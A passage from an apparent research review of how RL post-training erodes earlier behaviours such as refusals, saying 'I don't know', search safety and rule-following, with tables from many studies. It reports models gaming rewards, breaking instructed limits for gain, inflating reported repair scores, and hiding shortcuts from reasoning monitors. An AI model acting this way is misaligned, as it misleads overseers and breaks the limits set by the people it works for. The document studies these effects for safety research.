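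They measured forgetting by what they call unrecovered loss. Let *m*(*q*, *t*) be the model's success rate on question *q* at checkpoint *t*. The unrecovered loss is the gap between the best success rate so far and the current one, averaged over questions:

$$\mathcal{F}(t) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_{\tau \le t} m(q,\tau) - m(q,t)\Big].$$

If a model once solved a question 80% of the time and now solves it 50% of the time, that question contributes 30 points to the unrecovered loss. An average score can hide such losses when other questions improve. Because the researchers estimate each success rate from a limited number of tries, the highest estimate so far is often too high by chance, and some unrecovered loss can appear even if the model has forgotten nothing. The difference between the two orderings is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

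| Task | Model | Imitation in original order | Imitation in random order | Ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Maths | Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Programming | Llama 3.2 3B | 12.4 | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3 | 2.8 | 7.9 |

Training in the original order caused more forgetting than training in random order in all six cases. The gap was largest for Llama on programming, where the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 in random order. The model trained in the original order also solved fewer problems on a single try at the end of training, 53.2% compared with 57.0%. Imitation penalises no trajectories, so forgetting can occur without penalties.

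Shen and colleagues attribute the effect to the way RL changes its own training data. Questions stop contributing to GRPO's updates once the model masters them, and may return if it forgets them. The model's style of answering also changes during the run. Training on the trajectories in order reproduces these shifts, while shuffling removes them. In the Llama programming runs, both versions fitted the latest answers about equally well, but the one trained in order gradually became worse at fitting earlier answers. Similar forgetting occurred when the researchers kept questions the model had answered correctly every time, so the loss of mastered questions is only part of the explanation.

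In the last column of the table, unrecovered loss averaged 7.7 points over the six cases under ordinary GRPO, which uses penalties, and 8.2 under imitation in the original order. This is only a rough measure of the effect of penalties, because the RL and imitation runs also differed in their training settings and final levels of skill. But it doesn't suggest that penalties make this kind of forgetting much worse.

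Penalties did affect the experiment indirectly. The saved trajectories came from GRPO runs, where penalties for wrong answers changed the model and so helped determine which successes appeared and when. A run of 1–0 REINFORCE would have produced a different sequence. The experiment shows that a model can forget while imitating successes, but the penalties may have made the sequence of successes more or less damaging.

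The forgetting was also observed only on the kind of task used in training, and refusals and honesty were not tested. *Retaining by Doing* found milder results on unrelated tasks, where SFT on answers from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. The two findings are compatible because a model can get worse at some maths problems while training on others and still keep the skills it uses on other tasks.

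### How much depends on the learning rate

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) challenges the assumption that each method had suitable training settings in comparisons between RL and SFT. It repeats four of the experiments from *Retaining by Doing*, first with SFT settings based on the original code and then with lower learning rates and smaller batches. A smaller batch gives more updates in the same number of passes through the data, so the model can still learn the task in smaller steps. Each cell gives the change on the trained task, followed by the average change on five other tests.

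| Model and task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of SFT's forgetting disappeared with gentler settings. The 8B model then retained about as much as it did under GRPO, although the 1B model still retained more under GRPO. Much of RL's apparent benefit in these experiments therefore came from comparing it with SFT at unnecessarily aggressive settings.

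This weakens the claim that on-policy samples are the main reason RL retains more. It is not evidence that penalties cause forgetting, since SFT has none. But it makes small differences between RL methods harder to interpret. Adjusting SFT's learning rate and batch size changed the drop on other tasks by as much as 34 points, while removing the penalties from RL changed it by at most 4.3. A slightly better learning rate for one method could easily produce a 4.3-point gap.

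The challenge applies less clearly to Shenfeld and colleagues, who had already tried SFT learning rates and batch sizes as low as the gentler settings for the 8B model on MMLU. They still found substantial forgetting when training on chemistry questions. Joshi and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on questions from the same source, and it gained 34.6 points while losing only 1.4 on earlier skills. The models differ in size, but neither paper explains why the results disagree.

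Joshi and colleagues also report a separate score for each safety set, which the averages in *Retaining by Doing* don't show. They do this for SFT and for self-distillation fine-tuning, a form of on-policy distillation. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model that has seen a correct answer acts as the teacher. Training moves the model's token probabilities towards the teacher's. This can make some sampled tokens less likely, but there are no rewards, so no trajectory has a negative advantage. For both sets, a judge model assesses each response against the dataset's labels, and higher scores are better.

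| New task | Method | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5 | 77.2 |
| Chemistry | SFT | 18.0 | 75.1 |
| | Self-distillation | 13.4 | 73.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 17.6 | 73.8 |
| | Self-distillation | 15.8 | 74.3 |
| Bar exam questions | SFT | 10.7 | 65.2 |
| | Self-distillation | 11.8 | 70.9 |

Both safety scores fell in all six runs, even though the researchers had picked training settings that balanced new learning against retention. None of the new tasks was about refusing harmful requests, so this erosion looks like a side effect of the training, and it happened without reward-based penalties. On-policy samples did not reliably prevent it. After training on chemistry, self-distillation, which uses such samples, had lost 8 points on WildJailbreak, while SFT had lost fewer than 4.

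General benchmarks can also be a poor substitute for safety tests. In the same six runs, MMLU moved by less than half a point. At the highest learning rate, tests that require a written response, including the two safety sets, fell by about 20 to 49 points on average, while multiple-choice tests fell by 3 to 8. Most of the tests that Shenfeld and colleagues used are multiple-choice, so a model could do well on much of their set after losing some of its refusals. Their approach has some support, because Joshi and colleagues found that losses on most benchmarks tended to rise and fall together from run to run. A method that preserves everything else is therefore at least more likely to preserve safety, but Joshi and colleagues did not check whether this pattern holds for RL.

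### When on-policy RL is not enough

Work on robots gives another reason not to rely on on-policy samples alone. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They used GRPO with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, to teach a 7-billion-parameter model one manipulation task after another without access to earlier tasks. They measured forgetting as the average fall in success on earlier tasks after the model had learned later ones.

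With GRPO, LoRA and the large pretrained model together, forgetting was only 0.3 points. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

| Change | Forgetting | Change in average success from start to end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | +24.3 |
| SFT in place of RL | 78.7 | −27.0 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 40.9 | −49.6 |
| Small model with 12 million parameters | 11.4 | −53.7 |

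Forgetting was worst under SFT, which had no penalised samples, but the two other modified versions kept GRPO and still failed badly. The small model's average success fell the most, from about 67% to 13%, although its forgetting figure looks moderate. Hu and colleagues conclude that on-policy RL alone is not enough to prevent forgetting.

A larger version of LoRA changed the weights in about as many directions per layer as full training did, yet its forgetting was still only 0.6 points, so limiting the number of directions does not fully explain LoRA's benefit. The total change to the weights was about a tenth as large as in full training and more even across layers. The researchers suggest that full training overwrote a few layers heavily.

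The collapse may also have come from too high a learning rate. The model ended far below its starting level, so it both forgot and failed to learn, and a learning rate that suits LoRA can be too high for full training. The SFT results from Joshi and colleagues make this a serious alternative, and running full training at several learning rates would test it. In either case, GRPO used penalised samples both when forgetting was 0.3 points and when it was 40.9, so their presence alone can't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues did not run full training with rewarded samples only, so penalties may still do more damage when all the weights are trained.

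## Refusals, honesty and format before and after RL

Most tests of refusals and honesty compare a model before and after a whole RL stage. To link a loss of safety to penalties, researchers also need to examine which behaviours the training rewarded and which answers it made less likely.

### Refusals after RL on maths and programming

Cho and colleagues derived a bound on changes in safety and compared six RL-trained Qwen2.5 models with the models they started from. Five were trained on maths and one on programming, with rewards for answers that a program could check. The researchers also tested two reasoning models made by applying SFT to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

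The test used 1,418 harmful requests from five collections, the largest being I-BeaverTails with 1,000. One automatic grader scored each response from 0 to 4 for harmfulness. Another judged whether each response was harmful, and the harmful rate is the share it judged harmful. A reward for correct maths or code does not depend on how the model answers such requests, so any loss of safety would be collateral erosion.

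Across all requests and models, the average harmfulness score fell by 0.019 after RL and rose by 0.828 after SFT. The harmful rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. Cho and colleagues conclude that RL of this kind can improve reasoning without weakening safety.

The RL average combines models that changed in opposite directions. The table gives the harmful rate on I-BeaverTails, in per cent. REINFORCE++ is a variant of REINFORCE.

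| Starting model | RL stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, GRPO | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, GRPO | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Programming, GRPO | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths, GRPO | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Maths, GRPO | 9.9 | 15.7 |

Only the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B became safer. That model is a maths specialist that gave harmful responses to most of the requests before RL, so it had few refusals to lose. When all five collections are weighted by size, harmful responses fall by an average of about 3.3 points over the six runs, close to the published figure. Without those two runs, they rise by an average of 2.4 points. In the three runs that started from chat models, the only starting models with substantial safety training, they rise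 by 2.3 points.

Most of these rises are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is the 32B model, whose harmful rate on I-BeaverTails rose by 5.8 points, about four times the standard error of the difference. Its rates on the four smaller collections hardly changed. The two graders also gave different results for the programming model, whose average harmfulness score on I-BeaverTails fell from 1.45 to 1.20 while its harmful rate stayed about the same.

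The 32B model also allows the fairest comparison with SFT, because both SFT models started from it. Their harmful rates on I-BeaverTails were 27.5% and 50.3%, far above the 15.7% after RL. But the SFT models also learned much more, reaching 60.0% and 53.3% on AIME 2024, while RL raised the 32B model's score from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one extra problem out of 30. On a set of competition maths problems, RL raised its score from 81.6% to 82.2%. An RL stage that improves a model so little has little opportunity to erode its safety behaviours, so these results do not show that RL would stay safer than SFT at the same level of skill.

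The test prompts may also have affected the results. Cho and colleagues tested the models with the same template they used in their own RL training. It left out the markers that chat models normally see around each turn and ended by telling the model to think step by step. Harmful requests therefore looked more like training prompts than they would in ordinary use, which makes it more likely that RL training affected the responses to them. The rise in the 32B model's harmful rate might be smaller in a normal chat. Cho and colleagues also found that changing the template changed that model's harmfulness scores.

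None of these results isolates the effect of penalties. GRPO and REINFORCE++ both give negative advantages to below-average answers, so the gap between their results for the maths specialist can't come from only one of them using penalties.

### Search agents that refuse in words

A model that uses tools can refuse a request in its answer and still act on it through a tool. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, tested for this after using PPO and GRPO to train chat models to answer factual questions with a search engine. The models were three Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion.

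A correct answer earned a reward of 1.0 if it was in the required format and 0.8 if it was not. A wrong answer in the required format earned 0.3 if the model's search had retrieved pages containing the correct answer and 0.2 if it had not.

The safety test used 1,170 harmful instructions from four existing benchmarks. A judge model rated how firmly the tested model refused, how harmless its whole response was and how harmless each search query was, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is safer. On a sample of 100 requests, the judge's ratings were usually close to those of human raters, who tended to give lower scores.

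The models mostly kept refusing on ordinary prompts after RL. With search limited to a local copy of Wikipedia, the 7B Qwen model scored 91.8 for refusal before RL and 92.5 after, and Llama scored 96.2 and 97.1. With web search, Qwen scored 95.8 before and 91.1 after, and Llama scored 98.8 and 97.2. The RL-trained Qwen model often declined and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the act.

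However, some of its searches were harmful, and other models did worse. The RL-trained Llama model made harmful queries in 57% of cases with web search. The 14B Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for search safety. The original chat models rarely searched when they refused, so there are no comparable figures from before RL. The results therefore show a risk in the trained models, but not how much of it RL added.

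In the next test, the models searched before they had a chance to refuse. The 7B Qwen model's search safety fell from 72.3 to as low as 22.7, a 69% drop, and Llama's fell from 37.5 to 11.4, a 70% drop. Refusal fell by up to 24% and answer safety by up to 32%.

The 69% fall reported by Yang and colleagues compares the RL-trained model with and without the early search, according to their detailed results, although their abstract presents it as a fall relative to the original chat models. With the early search, the original models already scored low, at about 36 for Qwen and between 23 and 28 for Llama. The lowest scores after RL are 11 to 16 points below those, so RL did make the searches less safe, but by much less than 69%. The trained models also went on to make further harmful searches, while the originals more often switched to safer topics.

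### Why the searches became less safe

Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in search safety to a conflict between RL and the earlier safety training. A search query that closely repeats a factual question is likely to retrieve the answer, so RL rewards close repetition. Safety training had taught the models to replace a harmful request with a harmless one. Across checkpoints saved over 200 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose as search safety fell, which fits this account. In the early-search condition, the trained models' queries were also closer in meaning to the harmful requests than the same models' queries on ordinary prompts.

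The researchers looked for the same change in the models' hidden states and found a direction along which the states at the start of a query differed between harmful and harmless searches. Pushing the original Qwen model's states towards the harmless end raised its search safety from 36 to 65, which is good evidence that the direction affects the queries. After 200 steps of RL, the states lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as in the original model. For Qwen, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that controls refusal, which may be why its refusals persisted while its searches changed.

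If this explanation is right, the loss is mostly direct erosion. The reward favoured literal queries, and a reworded query that missed the answer would usually have scored below average and been penalised. The training questions were harmless, though, so the habit of writing literal queries still had to carry over to requests the reward never scored. Training did not penalise refusals in this way, because the training questions gave the model no reason to refuse.

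GRPO left search safety lower than PPO did. Yang and colleagues suggest that GRPO reinforces literal queries more strongly because it gives every token in a successful trajectory the same credit. This explanation concerns rewarded samples, but no run trained on those alone, so the experiment does not show how much the penalised samples contributed.

### A penalty term that restored search safety

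Yang and colleagues' remedy was to add a penalty to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max\!\big(0,\; \hat{h} \cdot \hat{d}\,\big).$$

Here *ĥ* is the hidden state at the start of the search query and *d̂* is the harmful direction, both scaled to length 1. The researchers computed the hidden state with a frozen copy of the original chat model, so training could not lower the penalty just by changing how the model represents the same text. They trained only on ordinary factual questions, but about 10% of Qwen's queries and 14% of Llama's still fell on the harmful side of the direction, by an average of 0.04. With λ set to 16, a typical deduction was 0.64, which would cut the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.36.

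After 200 steps with the penalty, Qwen scored 39.7 for search safety in the early-search condition, compared with 37.0 for the original model, and Llama scored 24.8, compared with 22.5. Accuracy on factual questions hardly changed. The penalty restored search safety to its level before RL, which was low, and Llama's refusal score ended about four points below the original's.

A control run that used a random direction instead of the harmful one showed no improvement. But none of about 30,000 training queries fell on the positive side of the random direction, so the penalty never applied and the run amounted to ordinary training. The control therefore doesn't show whether a penalty on some other property of the queries would also have helped.

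In another run, the researchers trained only on harmful requests, and rewards differed only because of the penalty. The model either stopped searching or wrote a placeholder instead of a query. The penalty discouraged unsafe queries, but nothing rewarded the model for searching well. When the researchers added ordinary questions, which carried a task reward, search safety recovered about as well as it did with ordinary questions alone.

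In the successful runs, penalties helped protect a behaviour that the task reward was eroding, so penalising samples does not always harm safety. The effect depends heavily on which samples are penalised.

### Whether RL penalised "I don't know"

Shi and colleagues found that models became worse at declining unanswerable problems after RL on solvable maths. RL could penalise the safety behaviour itself in this setup, because "I don't know" earned no more than a wrong answer, but whether that counts as a penalty depends on the baseline.

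The researchers used PPO, whose baseline is an estimate of the expected reward. On a problem the model solves half the time, the baseline is about 0.5, so both "I don't know" and a wrong answer have an advantage of about −0.5. On a problem the model never solves, the baseline is close to zero, so "I don't know" receives almost no penalty. Training therefore penalised the phrase mainly on problems the model could often solve, where it was the wrong response. The harm arose because the model also became less likely to say "I don't know" on problems with no solution.

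Leaving out the penalties would not have prevented this, at least on average. Suppose a model solves a problem in 50% of its attempts, gets it wrong in 20% and says "I don't know" in 30%. Treating each outcome as a single token, the expected changes in the logits are:

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a baseline of 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Rewarding only correct answers | +0.25 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

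Rewarding the correct answer makes a wrong answer and "I don't know" less likely, just as much as penalising them would. "I don't know" falls furthest because it was more common than a wrong answer before RL. RL therefore erodes "I don't know" directly, with or without penalties.

The loss extended beyond maths. Shi and colleagues also tested factual questions without an answer, such as where all aliens are located. After the maths training, which included no such questions, all four models declined fewer of them than before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 9% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 1%.

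Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions reversed the effect in three of the four models. Each cell shows the percentage after standard RL, then the percentage after RL with the unanswerable problems included.

| Model | Unanswerable maths declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | School maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 / 81 | 1 / 94 | 90 / 88 |
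| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 / 85 | 9 / 99 | 90 / 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 / 79 | 1 / 70 | 83 / 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 / 4 | 16 / 35 | 80 / 80 |

Definite answers to the unanswerable problems became the penalised samples. In the two chat models, the change often took fewer than 50 steps. Replacing only 1% of the problems had little effect, and the small maths model declined most unanswerable problems only when 30% of the problems were replaced.

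The mixture also lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 57% to 50% on one set of competition problems. With half the training problems unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%. Some of this drop may reflect excessive caution, because the tests count "I don't know" on a solvable problem as a failure. The training data could have encouraged this caution. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 13% of the supposedly unanswerable problems did not meet their standard, and some of those may have had an answer.

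The high scores on factual questions are also hard to interpret. A model that declines 99% of unanswerable questions may have learned to recognise them, or it may now decline most factual questions. Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in maths, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Format and stated rules

Loss of format-following is harder to find, partly because RL often rewards format directly. Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.2 from the reward when a correct answer broke the required structure, and Olmo 3's RL stage included prompts with checkable instructions. A better test for erosion as a side effect would use a model whose RL was unrelated to the instructions in the test. The GRPO runs on general knowledge and arithmetic in *Retaining by Doing* come close. Their average scores across five tests barely changed, but only one of those tests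 was IFEval, so the averages could hide a small loss of format-following.

Some instructions matter more than a word limit, such as a cap on how much of a paid service an agent can use, or a requirement that a test report describe the current version of a program. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied whether RL weakens obedience to such rules when breaking them earns more reward. The tasks were simulated workflows for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The instructions stated the rules, and the model could always finish the task within them. But the software did not enforce the rules, and at least one way of breaking them earned more reward than the best possible result within them.

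Suppose two attempts stay within an instructed limit on service calls and earn 0.6, while two exceed it and earn 0.9. The mean is 0.75, so the attempts within the limit have an advantage of −0.15 and the others +0.15. GRPO then penalises the attempts that followed the instructions, which directly erodes that behaviour. The expected update is again the same if only the rewarded attempts count.

As expected, training on the task reward alone made the model break rules more often. In a task that limited calls to an external service, the trained model completed more genuine work but also broke the limit for gain far more often. In a software repair task, the reported score rose almost to its maximum while the amount of actual repair fell. The model also broke rules in some cases where the starting model had never done so in the recorded attempts. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks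 rewarded rule-breaking, 97.9% of attempts on one test task broke a rule for gain after 128 updates.

Shen then subtracted 1 from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule. In the example above, the two disobedient attempts would score −0.1 instead of 0.9. The mean would fall to 0.25, and the advantages would become +0.35 for obeying and −0.35 for disobeying. With a deduction of only 0.2, disobeying would still score higher, at 0.7 against 0.6. Obeying is the best strategy only if the deduction exceeds the most a model can gain by breaking the rules.

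On 32 tasks unlike those in training, with requirements that changed during the work, the model trained with this penalty finished without breaking a rule in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the task reward alone. Both models completed all the work, so the penalty did not improve safety by making the model do less. The penalised model also learned to use extra permissions when the instructions granted them. The penalty worked less well on shortcuts a model had already learned, which it only partly removed.

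### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Shen's penalty acted on what the model did, but training can also act on what a model writes about its actions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that put direct training pressure on the model's written reasoning and did not contribute to any production model. Google looked for shortcuts, often called reward hacks, which earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

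Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them not mentioned in the reasoning, would have become 126 by the end, 46 of them not mentioned. A count based on the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80 even though the total rose.

A penalty on admitted shortcuts would produce this pattern. Suppose the model takes the same shortcut in four attempts and each earns a reward of 1, but two lose 0.5 because the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning. The mean reward is 0.75, so the attempts that mention the shortcut have an advantage of −0.25 and the other two have +0.25. Training then discourages mentioning the shortcut but not taking it. If the penalty lowered all four rewards equally, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this group. It could learn to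 avoid the shortcut only if the group included an attempt that didn't use it.

Shortcut-related wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google removed "thought visibility". This presumably means that the reasoning was no longer available to the scorer. Google takes the result as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first run. The evidence is limited to one small run and one comparison, and the quoted comparison covers only the wording, not the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned.

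This is the clearest case here of training pressure damaging a behaviour that matters for safety. The erosion is direct because the pressure fell on the reasoning itself. Unlike refusing, mentioning its shortcuts may be something developers never trained the model to do, but people who monitor a model's reasoning depend on it.

Even if a penalty term was the cause, the effect would come from the scoring, not the sign of the advantage. In the example, adding 0.5 to the reward for silent attempts would give the same advantages as subtracting 0.5 from the reward for candid ones. Keeping the deduction but leaving every penalised trajectory out of the update would still reward silence.

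### What the comparisons leave open

Shen compared runs with and without a penalty term, as did Yang and colleagues. Shi and colleagues changed which answers earned a reward, and Google compared runs with and without pressure on the reasoning. Each of these changes could alter which samples training penalised, but it also altered what the model had to do to score well. Google's comparison comes closest to isolating one kind of pressure, because the runs differ only in whether the reasoning was visible, according to the quoted account. None of the studies kept the reward the same and removed only the trajectories with negative advantages, and Cho and colleagues did not vary the penalties.

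Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. A more direct test of the penalties' role would repeat Yang and colleagues' GRPO training with every negative advantage set to zero, stop at the same accuracy on factual questions, and measure search safety again. If the searches became just as unsafe, the reward for literal queries would be enough to explain the loss.

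## What happens when several RL stages follow one another

Developers of large models often run several RL stages in a row, each with its own prompts and rewards. The rewards and penalties in later stages may weaken a behaviour the model learnt earlier. Some developers have reported that their models lost some of what they had learnt when moving from one stage to the next. They have tried restoring it afterwards, ordering the stages so that less is lost, and merging the stages into one.

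### Repairing the losses with distillation

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. After SFT, the developers trained the model with reasoning RL on maths, science, code and problems that need tools, then agentic RL on software engineering and search, and then general RL, which rewarded accuracy, instruction following and a natural, empathetic style. They left KL anchoring out of the reasoning stage to speed up learning. They warn that training on distinct objectives in sequence can cause "cumulative degradation" of earlier capabilities, and they added a final stage of on-policy distillation to recover them.

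In this stage, the teachers are earlier versions of the same model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call this use of distillation "behavioral consolidation", because it carries behaviour from one stage to the next instead of compressing a large model into a small one. The procedure in *GLM-5* works as follows:

1. The developers keep the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers.
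2. They draw prompts from each teacher's own RL training set and mix them in chosen proportions.
3. The student, which is the current model, writes one answer to each prompt.
4. The teacher for that prompt computes the probability it would have given each token of the answer.
5. Each token gets its own advantage, which replaces the usual one based on rewards:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

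6. The trainer updates the student with these advantages, using batches of 1,024 answers.

One answer per prompt is enough because the trainer compares it with the teacher's probabilities, not with other answers.

This repair also uses penalties, but applies them to single tokens instead of whole trajectories. Suppose the answer to a harmful request can start with "I", which begins a refusal, or "Sure", which begins a compliant answer. The teacher gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but later training has moved the student to 0.6 and 0.4. The advantage is +0.41 when the student samples "I" and −1.39 when it samples "Sure". Averaged over samples, the update raises the logit of "I" by 0.43 and lowers that of "Sure" by the same amount. About three quarters of this change comes from penalising "Sure".

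The average advantage in this example is −0.31. It can never be positive, because it equals the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Penalties therefore outweigh rewards in a method that developers use to reverse forgetting.

Recovery is slower if the student has almost stopped refusing. When the student's probability of producing "I" is 0.01, the expected push on that token's logit is only 0.07, because the student rarely produces the refusal that the teacher would reward.

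*GLM-5* describes this stage without giving scores from before and after it, so the size of the loss and of the recovery is unknown. Refusals would recover reliably only if the prompts included harmful requests and the teacher used for those requests refused them. The listed aims of general RL include reducing factual errors and hallucinations, which is relevant to honesty, but they do not mention refusals.

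### Choosing the order of stages

NVIDIA's researchers tried to prevent losses through the order of the stages. Training for their first model of this kind, described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), moved from general to specialised stages. It began with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects human preferences, followed by instruction following, maths, code and software engineering. RLHF came first because it made answers less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for reasoning within the length limit.

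In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the RL stages for a later model with 30 billion parameters. They argue that the best order depends on how each model behaves after SFT.

| Stage after SFT | Training material | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following RL | Checkable instructions, such as word limits | 180 |
| Multi-domain RL | Multiple-choice science, tool calls, structured output | 70 |
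| On-policy distillation | Maths, human preferences and the two earlier stages | 40–50 |
| RLHF | Human preferences, with some safety data | 30 |
| Long-context RL | Questions about long texts | 30 |
| Code RL | Competitive programming | not given |
| Software engineering RL | Code repair, then full agent tasks | 40–50 for code repair |

The researchers moved instruction-following training to the first stage because it lowered scores on ArenaHard, a test of human preferences, while RLHF hardly affected instruction following. A later RLHF stage could therefore restore those scores without undoing the gains in instruction following. But when they also trained the model in the RLHF stage to answer without reasoning, instruction following fell so far that they could not fully recover it.

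The researchers gave long-context RL its own stage because mixing in other material hurt unrelated benchmarks. They combined three kinds of task in the multi-domain stage because they saw no losses from training on them together.

The chosen order reduced forgetting, but scores still drifted as the number of training environments grew. Verifiable-reward RL also often shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its maths. The researchers therefore added the distillation stage, with a different teacher for each area. The maths teacher was the checkpoint from straight after SFT, which suggests the first two RL stages had made the model worse at maths. The table shows the available scores around particular stages.

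| Benchmark | Before | After | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (instructions) | not given | 83.1 after instruction-following RL | 82.9 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.9 | 92.0 after distillation | 92.4 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 71.5 | 85.5 after distillation | 88.2 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 40.6 | 71.0 after distillation | 78.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 49.8 | 50.8 after code-repair RL | 50.2 |

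The AIME result comes from a trial of distillation on maths alone, which brought the student's score back up to its teacher's. If the trial began from the checkpoint after the first two RL stages, those stages had lowered the score by about two points.

The IFBench row is the best evidence here on format-following. The score hardly changed over the six later stages, but the distillation stage reused instruction-following prompts, so it could have repaired an earlier loss.

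The researchers made only one update per batch of answers, so training was on-policy apart from small differences between the generating and training software. Old samples therefore can't explain the drift in this pipeline. Every RL stage used both rewards and penalties, and the researchers did not test either alone.

Safety training was a small part of the pipeline in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. The SFT data included about 4,000 examples of refusing unsafe requests, out of roughly 26 million. RLHF added a set of synthetic safety data and was the only RL stage with KL anchoring. Three more RL stages followed without safety data or KL anchoring. The paper's main results include no test of refusals, so they don't show whether the safety training lasted.

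### Merging the stages, and then replacing the merger

The Chinese company DeepSeek at first avoided putting a single model through several RL stages in sequence. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training separate specialists in areas such as maths, programming and search, then using their answers to train a single model. That model went through one RL stage that combined reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment. DeepSeek's stated reason was that merging these into one stage balances performance across areas and avoids the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training.

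Fixed rules set the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, with deductions for length. For general tasks, a language model graded each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. The trainer also skipped some penalised answers that had become too stale. The account of this stage does not include a comparison with a sequence of separate stages or the share of the alignment material that concerned refusals.

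In its next generation of models, DeepSeek replaced the merged stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this largely avoided the loss of performance often seen with mixed RL. DeepSeek had adopted merging to avoid a different kind of loss.

The distillation also differs from the version in *GLM-5* by comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position, not only for the sampled one. In the example above, the student would receive the full correction towards "I" whichever word it had sampled. DeepSeek chose this method because estimates from single tokens were noisy and often made training unstable.

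In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared mixed RL with distillation from RL-trained specialists. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on combinations of three maths datasets and tested it on competition problems that they classed as outside the training distribution. Mixed RL left the model 15.7 points below its starting score on those problems, and distillation left it 11.2 points below.

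Part of the loss came from the specialists, which had become worse at such problems. But the student also lost points with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that outscored it on most of the tests. The student reached 99% of the teacher's score on the tests closest to the training data but ended 3.0 points below its own starting score on the harder competitions. Combining a capable teacher with broader training data removed the loss.

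These figures need some caution because the researchers sorted the tests by their results. They counted a test as inside the training distribution only if every RL specialist kept more than 97% of the original score on it, so the harder group was bound to contain tests on which at least one specialist had declined. But that rule does not explain why the student declined under a stronger teacher. If the same holds for safety, a teacher that refuses reliably would restore refusals only if the distillation prompts included harmful requests.

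### Controlled studies of a sequence

Company reports rarely give scores after every stage. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported them for Qwen3-8B-Base, which they trained on maths, web-style search, online shopping tasks and finally instruction following. They then tried three ways of repairing the final model. The table gives percentage scores on the test closest to each stage.

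| Model | Maths | Search | Shopping | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After maths | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
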